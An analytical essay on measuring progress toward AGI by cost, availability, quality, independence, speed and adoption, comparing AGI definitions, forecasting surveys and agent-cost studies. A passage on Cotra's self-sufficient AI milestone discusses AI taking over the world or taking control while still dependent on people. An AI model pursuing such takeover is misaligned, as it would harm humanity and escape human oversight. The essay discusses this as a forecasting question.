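# Measuring progress toward AGI on six attributes: cost, availability, quality, independence, speed and adoption

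## Why a single arrival date for AGI is ambiguous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it, rather than a single task such as playing chess. George Musser (2026) recalls in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a small group of researchers took up the idea in the 1990s, when people who talked about building thinking machines could be dismissed as cranks. Since then, the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, investors have put enormous sums into it, and forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive, usually by naming a year.

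A predicted year for AGI is useful only if people agree on what has to happen in that year. In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2023) contrasted AGI with nuclear weapons. Their arrival has an exact time, 5:29 on the morning of 16 July 1945, because a test explosion in New Mexico, known as Trinity, proved at that moment that they worked. Newman expected the arrival of AGI to be more like the rise of e-commerce, which can't be dated to a particular day.

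He gave two extremes. At one, engineers barely manage to run a single human-level intelligence, with no body, and it fills an entire data centre. At the other, a factory owner phones a supplier and gets a thousand affordable android workers on Monday morning. Two forecasters could agree about every technical fact and still name very different years, because one has the data centre in mind and the other has the androids. (Newman was responding to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose forecast of "transformative AGI" sits near the android end: AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and is in use at scale.)

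Events in September 2026 support the view that AGI's arrival can't be pinned to an exact minute. On 3 September, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that this might be the arrival of AGI, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But in an interview before the launch, which Bu Shuqing (2026) summarised for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, Brockman said that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

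A vote among experts would not have settled the question either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need the whole internet to learn.

Even if Brockman is right about Astra, saying that it has "arrived" leaves out who could use it and how reliably it worked. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI kept Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Fried added that nobody yet knew how well it would do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

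### What running an AI involves

A model such as Astra is a very large collection of numbers, which its developer sets through training that can take months. Anyone who has those numbers and enough suitable chips can then run the model, which is called inference. A company pays for a training run once, but someone has to pay for inference each time the model is used. This matters for dating AGI because a very capable model can exist while still being too expensive to use.

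Models take in and produce text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A 600-word letter is roughly 800 tokens. Developers measure and price the use of their models in tokens.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. A coding agent might open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error and try again. Every step uses tokens, including the failed ones, so even a short result can require a long, costly run.

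A copy is one running instance of a model doing one stream of work. Adding a second copy requires more chips but no further training, whereas a second radiologist needs as many years of training as the first did.

### Six attributes and how to measure them

Newman addressed this by splitting "arrival" into separate properties, and AI has to make progress on each. Six of them can be measured.

| Attribute | Unit | Low end | High end |
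|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Dollars spent on AI per human-equivalent hour of work | $1,000 | $1 |
| Availability | Copies that can run at the same time | A thousand | A billion |
| Quality | Standing among people who do the same work | Mediocre worker | World-class expert |
| Independence | Length of task, in human working time, that AI finishes without help | Minutes, with a person checking each step | Whole projects, with no supervision |
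| Speed | Elapsed time to an accepted result, compared with a person's | Slower than a person | Many times faster |
| Adoption | Share of the work that AI actually does | None outside trials | All the work it suits |

The ends for cost, availability and quality are Newman's. He left the units of the other three open.

Cost needs some care, because "an hour" can mean an hour on the clock or an hour's worth of work. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a competent person does in an hour, however long the AI takes over it. The hourly cost is what someone spends on AI to get that much done. Imagine an agent that uses $50 of inference per clock hour but gets through a person's hour of work in six minutes: its hourly cost is $5. Newman thought a human-level system at $1,000 an hour would be a laboratory curiosity, since most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred, and that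 at $1 it would be "profoundly transformative". (He conceded in a footnote that a *superhuman* system might be well worth the $1,000.)

Availability is easy to confuse with cost because the price rises when buyers want more copies than the world's chips can run, and buyers can't tell a scarce model from one that is expensive to run. Newman preferred to model the two separately. That seems right, because ending a shortage requires new chip factories while lowering running costs requires more efficient models, and these may not take equally long.

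Quality and speed are only loosely related. In Newman's example, a mediocre writer is unlikely to produce a great novel, however much time they have. People also tend to measure speed over too short a period. It should be measured from assigning a task to having an accepted result, including retries and human checking. If an agent drafts a contract in two minutes and a lawyer then spends three hours repairing it, the elapsed time is a little over three hours.

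The usual measure of independence is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, typically 50% or 80%. An AI with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours. The AI itself may well finish such a task in ten minutes.

Measured adoption depends heavily on whether one counts people or hours. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025) reviews an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

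Newman's list had four more entries, and each has a natural home among the six or beside them.

Training status is the difference between an infant, a fresh graduate and a seasoned worker. It belongs under speed, which includes how quickly a system learns a job. In an interview published as Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a newly built superintelligent system as an astonishingly bright 21-year-old. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it still couldn't run Apple. Ord estimates that it would need six months to 20 years to reach senior-level work, depending on the job.

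Real-world applicability has two parts, quality and adoption, and the radiology example in Newman's essay involves both. In 2012 a program named AlexNet made a breakthrough in image recognition, but eleven years later this had hardly affected the job market for radiologists. Part of the problem was quality, because training on ordinary photographs did little to prepare a system for medical scans. The rest was adoption, since hospitals restrict access to their data, each works differently, and regulators are wary of anything that might harm a patient.

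Reliability, safety, security and alignment (whether a system sticks to its intended purpose) share a single entry. They limit independence, because an unreliable agent shouldn't work unsupervised, and adoption, because buyers and regulators can reject a system. They don't fit perfectly under those two attributes, because a safety problem could stop progress on all six. Newman called safety a wild card that could, in the worst case, halt a whole project. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing.

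A physical body is best treated as a requirement for only some goals. An AI needs one to perform surgery but not to write software.

### Why each kind of work has its own value

Each of the six attributes varies by task within a single system. Newman observed that an AI might do some jobs unsupervised at a world-class level and be unready for others, and Astra's results seem to fit that pattern. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Because the tests differ in difficulty, these scores don't show how much better Astra is at one kind of work than another, and they can't sensibly be averaged.

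Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Much of this unevenness comes from training. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics or coding problem repeatedly, check each answer automatically and reinforce what worked. Most jobs can't be checked this way. Ord remarks that an AI learning to run a profitable cafe by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that the gap between clean tasks and messy ones is among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

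AI's time horizon can vary hugely within one occupation. For software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a time horizon at the end of 2026 of years to decades at a 50% success rate, but something like hours or days at 90%. Any single figure for AI's time horizon therefore depends on the kind of work and the success rate chosen.

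Cost varies across jobs because people's pay does. The useful measure is the cost ratio, which is the AI's cost for a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it. If an AI costs $50 per human-equivalent hour, the ratio is 0.25 for a lawyer earning $200 an hour and 2.5 for a clerk earning $20, so the AI is cheaper than the lawyer but more expensive than the clerk.

### A map instead of a date

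Newman concluded that a useful estimate should offer "a map of the rollout, not a single date". The map consists of milestones, each a set of thresholds (the levels that individual attributes have to reach) that must all hold at the same time. For someone worried about an AI-designed bioweapon, the relevant milestone is a few expert-level copies in one laboratory, while for someone worried about upheaval across the economy it is many millions of copies, probably with bodies. Some forecasters already use narrower targets. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* concerns an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

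Newman predicted that getting from the first instance in a laboratory to broad use across the economy would take years, and "probably decades". In *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), he wrote that his time unit for AGI appeared to be decades, and that it felt foolhardy to say so. He based his prediction mostly on precedents: chess programs took about 30 years to go from passable amateur to world champion, self-driving cars had shown how long the last 1% of a job can take, new chip factories are slow to build, and many businesses still relied on fax machines in 2023. Cost would be among the quicker attributes to improve, falling from $1,000 an hour to $1 in about six years on the trends he cited.

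These periods can't simply be added together, though, because AI can improve on several attributes at once. A milestone is reached when its last threshold is met, so the prediction of decades depends on the slowest attribute. The chess precedent also looks outdated, given evidence Newman himself supplied. In *Lab vs. Life* he noted that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, needed three hours of training to surpass every human at chess, while Waymo's driverless cars were still unfinished after 20 years of development. Waymo had to test its cars on real streets, whereas AlphaZero could practise inside a computer.

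Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, distinguishes, much as Newman did, between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap between the two will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. A capable enough AI could also handle its own installation, security and staff training, which slow adoption at most companies. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. That is faster than Newman thought probable, though Alexander's odds still give Newman a good chance of being right.

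Timing the whole rollout requires a starting point, and Brockman couldn't decide which of three models marked it. It is easier to take one kind of work at a time and record when AI first did it competently, then when AI that could do it became affordable, widely available, safe to leave unsupervised and commonly used. If those dates fall within a few years of one another for most kinds of work, Newman was wrong that the rollout would take decades.

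## What different AGI milestones require of each attribute

Milestones on Newman's map need a threshold for each attribute that matters, but most well-known definitions of AGI specify only how good the AI's work must be.

In its Charter, OpenAI says that AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2023) ran an essay contest about AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less".

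*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour is reached when they can do the same for every *occupation*. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both milestones.

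Google DeepMind's definition, set out by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in *Position* (2023), ranks AI by how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The top two levels require reaching the 99th percentile and outperforming every human, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

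*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead scores AI systems out of 100, where 100 means the AI matches a well-educated adult. The score covers ten mental abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 points.

The most specific milestone is the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It is an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best engineer at the AI company running it. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies for every human research engineer it employs.

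In the table below, "set" means the milestone's wording gives a level for the attribute, even a rough one, and "implied" means the wording indicates that the attribute matters but gives no level.

| Milestone | Cost | Availability | Quality | Independence | Speed | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Missing | Missing | Set: better than humans | Implied: "highly autonomous" | Missing | Implied |
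| Open Philanthropy contest | Set: roughly human cost or less | Missing | Implied | Missing | Implied: quick to train | Missing |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Set: cheaper than workers | Missing | Set: better than workers | Set: unaided | Missing | Missing, on purpose |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Set: cheaper than workers | Missing | Set: better than workers | Set: unaided | Missing | Missing, on purpose |
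| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Missing | Missing | Set: median skilled adult | Missing: graded separately | Missing | Missing, on purpose |
| AGI score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Missing | Missing | Set: well-educated adult | Missing | Set, for simple tasks only | Missing, on purpose |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Set: 5% of the company's computing power | Set: 30 copies per engineer | Set: the company's best engineer | Implied | Set: 30 times as fast | Missing |

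Only *AI 2027* gives a number of copies, which it can do because it covers one job at one kind of company. None of the seven sets a level of adoption. The Charter's "implied" for adoption is debatable. Morris and colleagues think that defining AGI by economic value implies deployment, since an unused AI produces no value, but one could also read the Charter as being about ability alone.

All seven definitions address quality, but even there they compare AI with people of different skill levels. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at their fourth level, the 99th percentile, and most other definitions at the second. Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI came with the first large language models belongs at the lowest level, a little above an unskilled person.

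A later DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a different comparison group. It proposes testing AI on ten mental faculties against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An AI could beat nearly all of these adults at legal reasoning and still be worse than most lawyers.

The speed entries need a similar warning. Hendrycks and colleagues measure skills such as reading speed, reaction time and how quickly an AI moves a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 3 out of 10, but an employer can't tell from those scores how long either would take to deliver a finished report. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want testers to measure it everywhere. They point out that an AI that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful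 than one that takes six hours.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is the set of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the measure of performance and B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The claim is undefined unless all four are specified.

Whether an AI meets a milestone can depend on the task mix alone. An AI that succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 40% of office paperwork would average 80% at a software company where coding makes up four-fifths of the work and paperwork the rest, but 65% at an insurer where the two are equally common. It would therefore meet a 75% threshold only at the software company.

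### Wording moves the date

The two AI Impacts questions have identical entries in the table, yet the combined forecasts were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

That is odd, because an occupation is either one big task or a bundle of smaller ones. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. The survey's authors don't know why the dates differ, but they suggest several possible reasons:

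- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious.
- People may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have given a date for adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it.

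If either of the last two is right, respondents were filling in thresholds for themselves.

The phrasing of the question also changed forecasts a great deal, even when the definition stayed the same. Among people asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, the combined forecast reached 50% at 17 years. Among those asked for its probability by a given year, it reached 50% at 34 years.

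The survey is now dated. It took place in late 2023, and its forecasts had already moved a long way from those of the 2022 edition, which gave 2060 and 2164. These forecasts are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a more recent survey, specifies more of the thresholds. Its panel answered questions in April and May about a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

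These dates come with a condition. The panellists were asked to suppose that, at some point before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. To get even odds overall, one therefore has to go to the point where the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' medians were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. (This is rough, since it treats the medians of many people as if they were one person's forecast.)

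The 2050 forecast is hard to compare with the older survey's 2047 because the two used different definitions and different groups of forecasters. The newer definition leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person, both of which should make the date earlier. But it also requires top-decile performance in every occupation, which should make the date later.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030. This comparison is cleaner because the same panel gave both forecasts in the same few weeks. The dates were 20 years apart, though a newspaper might call both milestones "human-level AI".

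The Open Philanthropy contest shows how forecasts can differ when a question leaves out thresholds. It asked for the probability that AGI would be developed by January 2043, and the organisation's own panel gave answers from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered less than 1% for "transformative AGI". *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* describes their model as requiring human-level robots in mass quantities for under $25 an hour. Some of the gap must come from real disagreement about technology, but some comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answering a harder question, since the contest's wording mentions neither mass deployment nor the $25 limit.

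### Working back from consequences

Newman instead chooses a consequence first and asks what AI would need to bring it about. For a biological weapon, the few expert copies he had in mind would have to understand the practical side of making and spreading a pathogen as well as its genetics, so the quality threshold is high. The other thresholds are low. At $1,000 an hour, ten copies each working 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 million, which a government could easily afford. Adoption hardly matters, since one user is enough. The independence required depends on that user's skill, because a trained biologist could correct mistakes that an amateur would miss.

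Newman asked whether AI would need thousands or millions of copies to speed up its own development, and how talented those copies would have to be. The superhuman coder milestone is one possible answer. A company with 1,000 research engineers would have 30,000 copies, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, so together they would do the coding of 900,000 such engineers. Counting copies alone would leave out their speed and skill. The milestone doesn't include deciding which experiments to run, so research might speed up much less than coding.

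In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd suggests a test for automated AI research that doesn't require counting copies of the AI. Research at a company counts as automated if progress would slow down more if the company stopped using AI than if it fired all its human researchers. The test covers cost, quality and speed together, since a company would weigh all three when choosing. But no company is likely to try it, and outsiders would have to trust the company's own estimate.

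Even the many millions of copies Newman describes, probably with bodies, would not be enough for economy-wide change. Cost also has to fall below wages in a great many jobs, and employers have to buy the systems. Independence matters more here than for a weapon because supervision takes people. If one person can oversee ten copies, 100 million copies need 10 million supervisors.

These consequences don't have to come in a fixed order, but a biological weapon requires AI to meet the fewest thresholds. A government that waits for signs of mass unemployment before worrying about biological weapons could be years late.

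### Should a milestone include deployment?

Morris and colleagues would call a system AGI if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. If the definition included adoption, a legal dispute or a cautious regulator could delay the milestone without any change in the technology.

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, takes the opposite view and proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

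A self-sufficient AI would have to repair the power grid to avoid shutting down. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up buildings to house them. Over time it would also need new science, as the easiest sources of energy and raw materials ran out.

An AI capable of all this would still not qualify if humans were running the power plants when they died and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" because she wants a milestone that exposes disagreements about the future, such as how long companies will take to automate their work once AI can do it. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to take no more than a couple of years, because they are lightly regulated and keen on new technology.

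Her thresholds require total independence, but adoption only in the industries that keep AI running. They could be met even if no hospital or law firm used AI. The cost ratio doesn't apply, since there are no human wages left to compare with.

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. At the start of 2026, she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She acknowledges there will probably be a confusing period when a few people still work in the supply chain and nobody knows whether they are replaceable. She also cautions against relying on the milestone as a warning, because AI could take control while it still needed people for physical work.

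Both sides have a point, because whether deployment matters depends on the consequence being considered. Deployment doesn't affect whether a few copies of a system could design a weapon, but economy-wide change involves deployment by definition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than either side in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical implications for anyone.

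### How precise does a definition need to be?

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, scores definitions of AGI on whether they could settle a public dispute, such as whether a contract or regulation that takes effect at AGI now applies. Each definition gets a low, partial or high mark on five criteria: whether it can be turned into a test, demands breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies the comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time.

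OpenAI's Charter gets "partial" on all five criteria. Aguilera Briones finds that it leaves open which occupations count, what quality is required, how much supervision is allowed, how much the work may cost and how long it may take. No definition rates high on all five criteria. DeepMind's levels rate high on breadth and autonomy, and the score from Hendrycks and colleagues rates high on testability, breadth and comparison.

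One person chose the criteria and gave all the marks, and nobody else has yet checked whether they would mark the same way. At least one judgement looks doubtful. The paper treats the Charter's position on autonomy as unstated, although the definition begins with the words "highly autonomous". (How autonomous is another matter.)

The paper gives the example of the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. That claim can hold if the tasks are ones AI is good at. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require it to match the adult on all ten abilities. By that standard, GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with 0% for storing long-term memories.

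A definition can do well on these criteria and still be a poor guide to what will happen. The ten-ability score is among the most testable definitions available, but a perfect 100 would not show whether the AI cost $1 or $1,000 an hour, or whether ten or ten million copies could run.

Defenders of the term "AGI" usually say that people need a word for the general direction of AI, and that a loose one will do. Aguilera Briones concedes that a term can be vague if it is meant only to give people a shared vocabulary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees up to a point. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, which is easy to point at from a distance. When AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, it didn't matter which part of the cloud someone meant. AI now meets some people's definitions and falls well short of others', so two people who say "AGI" may be picturing entirely different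 systems. Toner would rather name the specific change, such as fully automated AI research or AI that adapts as well as people do.

Todd also prefers precise milestones, but grants that they are less catchy and notes that almost all online searches are for "AI" or "AGI". By his own figures, though, only about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for, compared with 70% of people at the largest AI conference. This weakens the case for the catchy term, because it means that AGI is mostly a word specialists use with one another, and specialists are the people most likely to need the details.

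Some uses of the term AGI don't need a precise definition. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, without defining AGI. That is clear enough for a statement of purpose, but a contract that gave someone new rights when AGI arrived would need a definition.

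## Cost: what an hour of AI work costs and how fast it falls

Any forecast that AI will cost less than, say, $25 an hour depends on what an ability costs when an AI first shows it and how fast that price falls afterwards. People often confuse the two. A company could pay more every year for the best agent on sale even as last year's best agent became ten times cheaper.

Both questions need a measure that adjusts for task length, so hourly cost here means cost per hour of human work, not per hour the agent runs. If an agent's bill rises from $5 to $50 because its tasks have grown from one hour of human work to ten, the hourly cost is still $5, and its ratio to a given wage is unchanged.

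The cost of an hour of AI work is easy to calculate once the expenses are chosen, but people disagree about which to include. Some count only successful runs, while others also count failed ones. Human checking and any computing power the agent uses for experiments also cost money. Each choice can change the estimate severalfold.

### What the newest ability costs

Charts of AI's time horizon show agents finishing longer and longer tasks, but they usually leave out what the work cost. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, tried to supply those costs. Over the previous seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Developers had also made models far more efficient, so those figures alone couldn't show whether an hour of AI work was getting cheaper. If agents manage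 tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, their cost relative to human labour stays the same. If the cost per task grows faster, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit that estimates AI agents' time horizons by testing them on software tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time. He used a chart, published alongside METR's results for GPT-5, that shows the time horizon each agent reached as its budget grew. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs a model until extra money stops helping, and sometimes goes far past that point.

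Human engineers on that chart cost about $120 an hour, and an eight-hour task cost about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Agents had what Ord calls a sweet spot, where their hourly cost was lowest, and beyond it each extra dollar bought less. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, almost three times the engineer's rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. The cost per task therefore rose about 25-fold, from roughly $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long. xAI's Grok 4 was much cheaper, at 40 cents an hour rising to $13.

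Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at the point where a 10% larger budget lengthened the horizon by only 1%. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If he is right, the time-horizon trend shows what agents can do some time before anyone can afford to use them that way, and the delay grows with each generation of models.

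He listed several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the costs of o1, an older, expensive model, so the true figures might be several times lower.

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong came to the opposite conclusion, using METR's public records of individual attempts. It multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's market price, then divided the result by METR's recorded human cost for the same task. For each model, it took the median ratio across successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% time horizon. For current leading models, this median was roughly 3% of the human cost, and it showed no upward trend as horizons lengthened from minutes to hours.

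The author then asked how much slower progress would have been if companies had refused to pay more than a small fraction of the human cost. The calculation uses, for each task length, the probability that the agent succeeds and the probability that a successful run stays within the spending cap. The "affordable" horizon is the longest task for which the product of these probabilities is at least 50%. The author tried several caps, the tightest being 1/32 of the human cost, or $7.50 for a task that costs $240 when a person does it. With or without a cap, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months from 2024 onwards. Requiring 80% success gave similar doubling times of 2.8 to 3.1 months.

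Ord's figures were so much higher because they come from dividing the budget on METR's chart by the horizon. That budget is the most an agent may spend on any one task, so the calculation treats the maximum cost as the usual cost.

The way METR finds the horizon makes the mismatch worse. METR fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of every length, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An expensive success on a ten-hour task therefore raises the horizon, even if the horizon is only two hours. In GPT-5's case, Ord's method in effect divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reply, his method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

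The reply is persuasive that $350 and $120 are not what an hour of o3's and GPT-5's work typically cost, and Ord had already warned against relying on those figures. The reply also has better evidence on the trend because it covers more models, including newer ones, while the upward slope Ord found depended heavily on the two models whose prices METR had guessed.

Ord is still right that a single agent delivers less per dollar as its tasks approach the limit of its ability. In the reply's own data, once GPT-5's budget passed $10 a task, most of the further gain in its horizon came from costly successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. A company that needs an agent to work near that limit should expect to pay more than the median.

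The 3% figure is a low estimate of what an employer pays. It covers only successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Adding failures made little difference for most models but raised the ratio for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. The prices are also approximate, since METR's records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which cost more. These problems are unlikely to make a steep trend look flat. Employers also often have to pay someone to check whether the agent succeeded, whereas METR can score many of its tasks automatically.

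### Adding failures and checking

Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours at $120 an hour, for a total of $240. An agent attempts it for $7.20, or 3% of the engineer's cost, and succeeds half the time. After each attempt, an engineer spends 15 minutes checking whether the result is acceptable, which costs $30. If it isn't, the agent starts again.

With a 50% success rate, an accepted result takes two attempts on average and costs ($7.20 + $30) / 0.5 = $74.40. The cost ratio is 0.31, about ten times the ratio for the agent's attempt alone. Checking accounts for $60 of the $74.40, or about four-fifths.

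| Change to the example | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| No change | $74.40 |
| Inference ten times cheaper | $61.44 |
| Success rate of 80% instead of 50% | $46.50 |
| Checking takes half as long | $44.40 |
| Checking costs nothing | $14.40 |

A tenfold fall in the price of inference saves this employer only 17%. Making the agent more reliable or its work easier to check saves much more. The agent remains cheaper than the engineer as long as checking each attempt costs less than $112.80, or about 56 minutes of checking. Free inference would save little on work that takes nearly as long to check as to do.

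The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will work. This is often untrue. At the other extreme, the agent might always succeed on half the tasks and never on the rest. Retrying would then be pointless, and it would make sense to give every failed task to an engineer. The average cost would be 7.20 + 30 + 0.5 × 240 = $157.20, more than twice the original figure but still about a third less than using an engineer throughout. Real agents presumably fall between these two extremes.

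The example also assumes perfect checking. If the engineer wrongly accepted one in ten of the bad results, the cost per accepted result would fall to about $67.60, but one accepted result in 11 would be wrong. Careless checking makes AI look cheaper than it is, because the software faults and angry customers that result cost money later. The example also leaves out any harm an agent does during a failed attempt, such as deleting files.

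Some work has another large expense. METR (2026) measured agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time it takes to train a small language model. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave agents the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, to beat.

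METR wanted to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the worse one above it. METR estimated horizons of between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1% gain, $3,000 represents a gain of only about 1.2%, or 20 hours of human work. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because the improvements they seemed to find were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did better, but METR thought the contest's organiser would accept only about 70% of even the best models' changes.

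METR argues that running an agent twice does not double the gain, because agents are like apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They pick those apples cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds them gone. This would explain why agents beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. It also means that an agent's hourly cost on its first day at a problem can be a poor guide to its cost on the hundredth.

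Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because each agent had constant access to a cluster of high-end chips. A cost ratio based on tokens alone would have omitted most of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful and a better one could lower costs considerably, but it doubts agents would then have achieved much larger improvements. It also didn't test people and agents working together, which may well be cheaper than either alone.

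### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

At OpenAI, which uses agents very heavily, the median member of the research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and staff at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of up to $23,000 for the heaviest users.

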